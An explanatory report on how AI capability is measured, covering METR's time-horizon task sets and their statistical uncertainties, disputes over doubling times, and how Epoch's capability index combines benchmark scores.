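The tasks soon became too short to measure new models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. A horizon is well measured only if the set has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the length of those tasks, and small changes in a few results move it a long way. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

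In January 2026 METR replaced the task set, known as TH1, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only 5 of the 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

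The table gives 50% horizons from both sets, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row comes from a third set, TH2, which METR introduced in November 2026.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November version | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
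| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.4 h (0.7–2.4) | 1.7 h (1.0–2.8) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | 12 h (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | – | at least 16 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | – | about 40 h, on TH2 |

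The new tasks made progress look faster, although the models had not changed. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lower estimates for the early models and higher ones for the later models made the trend line steeper. Using only GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time fell from 172 days on TH1 to 151 on TH1.1. In METR's full fit for models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131.

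The doubling time shrank by roughly 20%, and the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, although METR describes this as 20% faster progress. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed with the new tasks. METR did not run the pre-2023 models on them, so it combined those models' old estimates with the new ones. The starting year affects this figure more than the task set does. On TH1.1, the doubling time is about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

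METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To isolate the effect of the switch, it compared five models on the old tasks in both systems. Opus 4.5's time horizon went from 289 minutes to 270, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. These changes were all within the confidence intervals, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better.

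Opus 4.6 came out a week after TH1.1, and METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty in the fit that keeps the estimated parameters from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimate to 12 hours and slightly raised the 80% horizon, as expected if the penalty had made the curve too flat. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

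The result surprised even people who follow these measurements closely. In mid-January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra expected it to exceed 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build tasks fast enough to measure it.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's TH1.1 tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons, so a model with a true horizon of 20 hours and one with 60 might have produced much the same results.

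Kinniment and colleagues published the next version on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. The update also introduced the MCI, an index METR uses alongside the horizons.

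In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The two figures fit the earlier estimates reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra came out 210 days after Opus 4.6. Going from 12 hours to 40 in that time is 1.7 doublings, or one every 121 days, which is close to the earlier estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is a rough check, because the two horizons come from different task sets and "about a working week" is a round number.

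Reports of the update can make the change of pace look smaller or larger than it was. Faisal and Newsroom America both give four months as the doubling time on the original chart, but the original figure was seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Four months is close to the later fit for models since 2023. Comparing the update's 3.6 months with seven would mix two different periods. The 3.6-month figure is also longer than the 89 days, or 2.9 months, that METR found in January for models since 2024.

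Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at 131 days and tenfold at 3.6 months. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the latest pace holds, a model with a 167-hour horizon would come out around April 2027, about two years before the central date in the 2025 paper.

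### What a horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person, partly because they look up less and often write a working program on the first try. But an agent that runs all night may be doing something that a programmer would finish in an hour.

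On tasks as long as its horizon, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR checked this for GPT-5 when its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a particular two-hour task can therefore learn more from trying the model on it a few times than from its average success rate.

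The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that models may fail simple puzzles about space or everyday physics that people solve quickly, and that some work would take a person extremely long but an AI very little time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that even within METR's task set, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI.

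The people METR times are new to each task and lose time finding their way around, so the horizon does not measure how much an experienced employee would get done in the same time. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results matched what their horizons predicted only when task length was measured in contractor time. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

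It is less clear what counts as a single task when the work takes weeks or months. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can usually divide up a month-long software project, and Cotra argues that they should nearly always divide up one that takes several years. On this view, most very long tasks are bundles of shorter ones, so agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some planning the work and others carrying it out.

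Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed rating such projects by the calendar time a large team would need, which may reflect their difficulty better than the hours one person would need alone.

### Horizons outside software

All the figures so far come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a cross-domain study, METR applied the same idea to other kinds of work and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed more than a hundredfold between domains. METR expects the range across all economically valuable tasks to be several orders of magnitude.

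If two domains have the same doubling time, the ratio between their horizons stays constant, and so does the delay between them. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so the trailing domain would reach any given horizon almost four years after the leading one if each doubling takes seven months, or two years after it if each takes 3.6 months. A model that can do 12-hour software tasks half the time would have a horizon of about seven minutes in a domain where horizons are 100 times shorter.

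## How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

A model's horizon can be wrong while the doubling time is right. If every task in METR's set took people only half as long as its rating, all the horizons would halve, and the trend line would drop by one doubling without changing its slope. Take two models released T days apart, with true horizons H₁ and H₂, and suppose the measurement multiplies them by errors e₁ and e₂. The measured doubling time is then

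d = T / (log₂(H₂/H₁) + log₂(e₂/e₁))

When two models' time horizons are compared to estimate the trend, an error common to both cancels out, and an error in only one matters less the more doublings separate them. Neither effect reduces the error in a single model's horizon. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

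The doubling time of 141 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 is fairly robust to uncertainty in either model's time horizon. Opus 4.6's interval is twelvefold, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the doubling time only varies between 106 and 168 days across it. Across GPT-4's interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, the doubling time varies between 120 and 158 days.

Over a short period, the same interval makes the doubling time very uncertain. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. The central estimates for those two models imply a doubling time of about two months, but the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval implies 20 days and the lower end implies almost no growth. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller because both models attempted the same tasks and so share some of the error. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous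 best.

### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the TH1.1 set has few tasks near the model's horizon. None of the tasks takes over 30 hours. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are guesses. In TH1, it timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of that length.

The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 37% on a 30-hour task. The available tasks are far too short to test the curve where it nears zero, so its right-hand side is mostly extrapolation. The problem is worse for stronger models. Two models with the same slope as Opus 4.6 and horizons of 20 and 60 hours would have predicted success rates of 53% and 69% on 16-hour tasks. With 31 tasks, the standard error of each rate is about 9 points, so chance could easily hide the difference.

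More runs at the same tasks would add little, because a seventh attempt would usually have the same result as the first six. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. These limits explain why METR warns that TH1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours, and why Mythos Preview has only a lower bound on its time horizon.

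There are so few long tasks that a handful can decide a result. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested this and several other weaknesses. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Excluding the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but cut that of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from four RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.6 nearly always completed and Opus 4.5 completed between 0% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also strong at the kind of optimisation problem found in those four tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

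The same weakness had already appeared at shorter horizons in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in that range. Since the topic of each task is public, a developer could raise its models' measured horizons by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter conceded that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a good defence of the long-term trend, but it doesn't make the estimates for individual recent models any less uncertain.

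### A curve that punishes easy mistakes

As METR's set ran out of hard tasks, the estimates also became more sensitive to how METR fits the success curve. For example, the penalty that METR corrected in March 2026 flattened every curve, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. This made progress look a little faster. With the uncorrected horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 136 days instead of 141.

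The corrected curve still predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. Such failures are very improbable under a steep curve, so even a few of them make the fitted curve flatter. For a strong model, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

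Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, including some that allow for occasional careless failures and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on unseen task families used the same slope for every model. Estimates for earlier models changed less, so METR's choice of curve probably makes the recent pace look slightly too fast.

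### How long do the tasks take people?

METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four.

Errors of this size probably make the horizons of the strongest models too long. Some tasks rank among the longest because their times were overestimated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than rated. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset without noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is shaky, though, because adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. A simpler check, which capped every task at 8 hours, lowered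 recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, included the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, unlike Barry's adjustments, raised the horizons, by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR leaves failures out because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

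The measured doubling time is not very sensitive to errors in the task-length ratings because the tasks span such a wide range of lengths, as Kwa also explains. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. Suppose the shortest tasks are rated correctly and the longest are rated at twice their true length, with the error growing evenly in between. The true range is then 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is only about 8% longer than the measured one.

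That reasoning fails if the errors are concentrated in the longer tasks. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that METR timed people on few of these tasks. If its estimates for the rest are consistently too high or too low, only the latest models' horizons are affected, so METR could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

An early check, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, repeated the original analysis using only tasks with measured human times, and the trend hardly changed. The notes offer two possible explanations. Either METR's guesses at the human times for the other tasks were good, or most of those tasks were so hard that no AI ever solved them, so errors in their length made no difference. The second explanation no longer applies, since Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest software tasks at least some of the time. The notes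 also raise the concern that contractors had a financial incentive to exaggerate their hours.

METR may have timed stronger people on harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. A fast expert makes a long task look shorter than it would be for a typical professional. If METR timed experts on the long tasks and typical professionals on the short ones, its graph understates the horizons of the strongest models. For instance, if the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 24 hours when measured by the same standard as GPT-4, and the doubling time would be 125 days. If weaker people did the long tasks, the graph would instead overstate the strongest models' horizons. METR states that the people it timed on software tasks have more experience than those it timed on machine learning or cybersecurity tasks.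 ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check for the bias.

The table shows the doubling time recalculated with these adjustments to Opus 4.6's time horizon, keeping GPT-4's at 4 minutes. The last row uses the invented example of the faster experts.

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 h | 141 days |
| Penalty from before March 2026 | 14.5 h | 136 days |
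| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | 150 days |
| Noise in human times removed | 7.6 h | 155 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 h | 157 days |
| Private tasks only, noise removed | 5.3 h | 168 days |
| Experts on long tasks twice as fast | 24 h | 125 days |

Between the lowest and highest rows the horizon changes more than fourfold, but the doubling time changes by about a third.

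### Is a longer task a harder task?

Even if every human time is correct, calculating a time horizon still requires assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on TH1.1's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

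In the flat stretch, a model that solves half of the 3-minute tasks already solves nearly half of the 30-minute ones, so a small improvement raises its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty on the steep part and a tenth of a unit on the flat part, and that models gain one unit of ability every four months. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings, and they have the same height on METR's graph. The first step, on the flat part, takes 0.33 units of ability, or under six weeks, while the second, on the steep part, takes 3.3 units, or about 13 months.

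GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, falls in this range, as do other models from the same period. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. It also predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's kind of curve, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

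Another result in Nguyen and Fithian's paper largely supports the trend despite this problem. They also estimated each model's general ability without reference to hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than the paper's own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line fit uses each model's results across all the tasks, so a flat stretch covering a few of them distorts it little. The graph therefore seems to be a good record of how ability has grown, though its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable, particularly for 2023 and 2024.

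The relation between task length and difficulty for AI may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the TH1.1 tasks stop. If tasks of between one week and one month turned out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons would rise quickly through that range without any unusual progress. If difficulty instead rose steeply with length, progress would appear to slow. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises the same problem for every measure of AI. Claims that progress is exponential, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists.

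Other datasets support the link between time and difficulty to varying degrees. *BRIDGE (2026)* estimated difficulty in a similar way and found that a straight line relating it to the logarithm of human time fitted METR's data well (R² = 0.81). That fit is compatible with a flat stretch over part of the range. The link is looser in *OSWorld 2.0 (2026)*, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. Agents struggled with 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people, but also with 44.4% of the easy ones.

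### Which tasks, and which trend line?

METR's choice of tasks affects the measured pace about as much as any adjustment in the table. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 reduced the doubling time since 2023 to 131 days and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The 131-day estimate is just inside METR's interval for TH1, 129 to 211 days, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents (2026)* notes that the two sets have 155 tasks in common. The two results are therefore not independent, and the fact that both show fast growth is weaker evidence than it would be if all the tasks had been new.

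The choice of tasks may also bias the results. According to Kwa, METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years, and tries to make them equally fair to people and AI. Kwa accepts that some selection bias may remain. Tasks that software can score are also the easiest for developers to train models on, which favours models over people.

METR found that an exponential curve fit the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It sees no point in fitting an S-curve until growth shows some sign of slowing, because tiny changes in the data would greatly change the level at which the curve flattens.

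The choice is much less clear on the later data. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the TH1.1 results, and all four fitted about equally well. In one, ability rises steadily, which makes horizons grow exponentially. Two allow faster growth, and one levels off. The steady curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). On a quadratic curve, one of the two that allow faster growth, models reached a one-month horizon ten months earlier than on the steady curve, and a 125-year horizon two years and seven months earlier. On the curve that levels off, they almost never reached either horizon.

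Kwa replied that the data since 2019 would probably rule out all of these curves except the exponential and a slightly faster one. Moss refitted all four curves to the full data and found that the conclusion barely changed, though a bend in the early results made any single smooth curve fit awkwardly. *METR Time Horizons* describes the bend as a change from threefold annual growth before 2024 to tenfold annual growth after it.

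Moss's other criticism concerned the 80% horizon. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and very hard ones lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For a leading model, Moss's method gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry agreed that random tasks were the right standard, but suspected that Moss's method treated errors in the guessed task times as real differences in difficulty. Barry's own analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Analysts working from nearly the same data therefore disagree about the 80% horizon by a factor of more than ten. In Moss's forecasts, switching from average to random tasks delays the forecast dates by ten to twenty months.

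The measured pace can depend on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People, like models, fail long tasks more often than short ones. Where the two reliability curves fall almost in parallel, a small improvement in the model moves their crossing point to much longer tasks. The faster figure is valid, but it measures something different from METR's, so the two should never be plotted on the same graph.

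### Which claims about pace survive?

The claim that horizons on software tasks have grown roughly exponentially since 2023, doubling every four to six months, holds under every error whose size anyone has been able to estimate. For the pace since GPT-4 to match the original trend's doubling time of 207 days, the true horizon of Opus 4.6 would have to be about 2.3 hours, less than half the bottom of its confidence interval. Combining the most pessimistic row of the table, 5.3 hours, with the top of GPT-4's interval gives a doubling time of 191 days, still slightly faster than the original trend. That combination would require two large errors in opposite directions.

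The estimates are too uncertain to support finer comparisons. The doubling times of 131 days on TH1.1 and about 110 days in reports of METR's November update differ by 16%, and changing the tasks has already moved the estimate by more than that. The 89-day figure for models since 2024 is even less reliable, because it covers a shorter period and depends more on the long tasks that nobody timed. The bias from faster experts is also unresolved, and could make the true pace faster than any of these figures.

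If today's measured horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date for reaching any given horizon shifts by the time 1.2 doublings take, or about five months at the TH1.1 pace. That error is tolerable for forecasts a year or two ahead. For longer forecasts, the choice of curve matters more than all the measurement errors combined, and there isn't enough data yet to tell which curve is right.

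## How are many benchmarks combined into one score?

METR's time horizons require specially built tasks, timing people as they do those tasks, and weeks of work on each model. The other main instrument, the combined capability index, uses existing benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fitting their statistical model to all the scores took a few seconds.

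Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, and the gaps are systematic because few people run a new model on a test that every recent model aces, or an old model on one where it would score zero. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the tradeoff in writing a single benchmark for all models. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can precisely distinguish only models near that level. If the questions range from very easy to very hard, only a few of them suit any given model, so the results are noisy.

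### Linking old tests to new ones

An early table from Epoch AI has results on three maths benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice for an American competition) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). These are five of its models:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
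| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
| o4-mini, high effort | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common, but a chain of shared tests connects them. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder than GSM8K, and those of the last two models show that FrontierMath is harder still. The first comparison is imprecise, because all five models in the full table that took both tests scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Those scores show that the gap in difficulty is large, but not how large. The other 36 benchmarks in the index at the time provide more links.

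To turn such overlaps into numbers, Ho and colleagues adapted item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. A model's predicted score on a benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve as METR's fit:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. The fit estimates all three from the scores, without human working times. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

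An invented example shows how the linking works. An old model scores 30% on an easy test. A middle model scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 70%. Assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1, and call the easy test's difficulty 100. Solving the formula for ability gives

θ = b + (1/a) · ln(p / (1 − p))

- The old model's ability is 100 − 8.5 = 91.5.
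- The middle model's ability is 100 + 22.0 = 122.0.
- The middle model's 20% means that the hard test is 13.9 points above it, at 135.8.
- The new model's ability is 135.8 + 8.5 = 144.3.

The new model is therefore about 53 points ahead of the old one, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing results, about 99% for the new model on the easy test and 1% for the old model on the hard one.

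Four scores are too few to estimate the slopes as well, and the slopes affect the result. If the hard test had a slope of 0.2, the new model's lead would shrink to 42 points. Real data has far more scores than unknowns and no exact solution, so a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the scores as closely as possible.

### What a point means

The scores alone don't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point is, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that those two models are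 at 130 and 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

An ECI score means nothing in isolation, as Epoch AI says, but it can be converted into expected benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
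|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point improvement looks small on one benchmark and large on the other, so a sudden jump on a steep benchmark is weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues had fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checked it on the rest. The line explained most of the variation (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same check, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, which covers similar subject matter to METR's tasks, had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse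 than assigning every model the average horizon.

### Intervals and best results

In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method for fitting the index. The earlier version looked for the single set of abilities and difficulties with the smallest squared errors. The current one starts from very broad assumptions about these values and works out how probable each combination is, given the scores. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change was made to better justify the uncertainty estimates and to allow direct comparisons between models.

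The new method assumes that scores scatter around their predicted values, with a standard deviation of 2s√(p(1 − p)), where s differs between benchmarks. The scatter is smaller near 0% and 100%, but the S-curve flattens even faster there, so extreme scores still reveal less about ability. Dividing the scatter by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate error in ability from a single score:

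error ≈ 2s / (a√(p(1 − p)))

For a benchmark with an s of 10 percentage points and a slope of 0.1, that is 4 ECI points when the model's expected score is 50%, about 7 at 90% and about 20 at 99%. After adjusting scores to a common range, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The two models that fix the scale have no interval, because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them. In a table from Epoch AI covering models up to August 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 with an interval 2.3 points wide, which is narrow because its score is close to GPT-5's. GPT-4's interval, from 120.8 to 130.1, is four times as wide. At the top of the table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If the errors in those two scores were independent, the chance that Fable 5 was the more capable model would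 be about 61%. The intervals don't account for error from a poor choice of benchmarks.

Epoch also used to score each setting of a model separately. Its early table has four entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 136.2 without extended thinking to 139.2 with the largest thinking budget. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, the index now gives each model one score, using its strongest result across all settings. The later table has one entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 141.8, though new data will have contributed to the increase.

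Using the best result comes closer to measuring a model's full ability, but it favours models that people have tested more often. If three settings of a model are equally good and each score has a random error of 3 percentage points, the best of the three scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The score of a model tested in only one setting isn't inflated in this way.

### How well does it work?

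One number per model accounts for most of the variation in the scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results was 0.71, and for those with more than 40 it was 0.81. These same scores were used in the fit, so the R² values measure how well one number summarises existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones. People who had used the models also found the ranking sensible.

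Ho and colleagues then tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated scores for benchmarks that became harder at a steady rate and models that abruptly started improving two, four or eight times as fast. They then fitted the index to these scores and looked for a bend in the line of the best models. The method had to estimate the date of the bend, and they counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

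When noise was moderate and the acceleration affected all models, the method detected a doubling of the pace of improvement within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long, while larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect.

But when the researchers generated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there were a one-in-five chance that the pace had doubled, and the method detected every real doubling, only about 40% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

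### Other composite indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages scores on a set of tests. The company Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, which makes the results more consistent than Epoch's mixture of sources, and an average is easy to understand. But an average has a ceiling. In the invented example, the new model would average 84% on the two tests if it scored 99% on the easy one as predicted. A model 20 points more capable would average 97%, and one 40 points more capable would average 99.6%. The index's maintainers therefore have to keep replacing tests and rerunning old models to keep the series comparable. Epoch can add harder benchmarks without rerunning everything, as long as enough models have scores on both the old and new ones.

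The index currently combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, which links to public code. Epoch runs some of the tests and takes other results from benchmark creators, independent leaderboards and model developers. Google DeepMind funded the paper on the method, but the index belongs to Epoch alone.

Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, started as a copy of Epoch's code. According to the web page *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. When links are sparse, a change in one result can shift other scores. In the example above, only the middle model connects the two tests, and if it had scored 95% instead of 90% on the easy test, the hard test and the new model would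 both move up by 7.5 points. The gap between two models on the same side of a weak link is unaffected, so Anthropic can still use the AECI to compare its own recent models.

OpenAI also has an index, the "OpenAI ECI", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) lists among the outputs of the company's research, next to lines of code changed and experiments run. A developer can include unreleased models and private tests in such an index, but outsiders then can't reproduce the result. METR, which does not sell models, has an index called the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November update.

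### What one number leaves out

A single score hides uneven abilities, which matters to someone choosing a model for one kind of work, such as coding. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led on software tests, with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra's overall lead came partly from a record 170 in maths.

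The pattern is older than these two models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch, whose analysis found that a second number would capture much of what the first missed. Burnham called the second number "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths.

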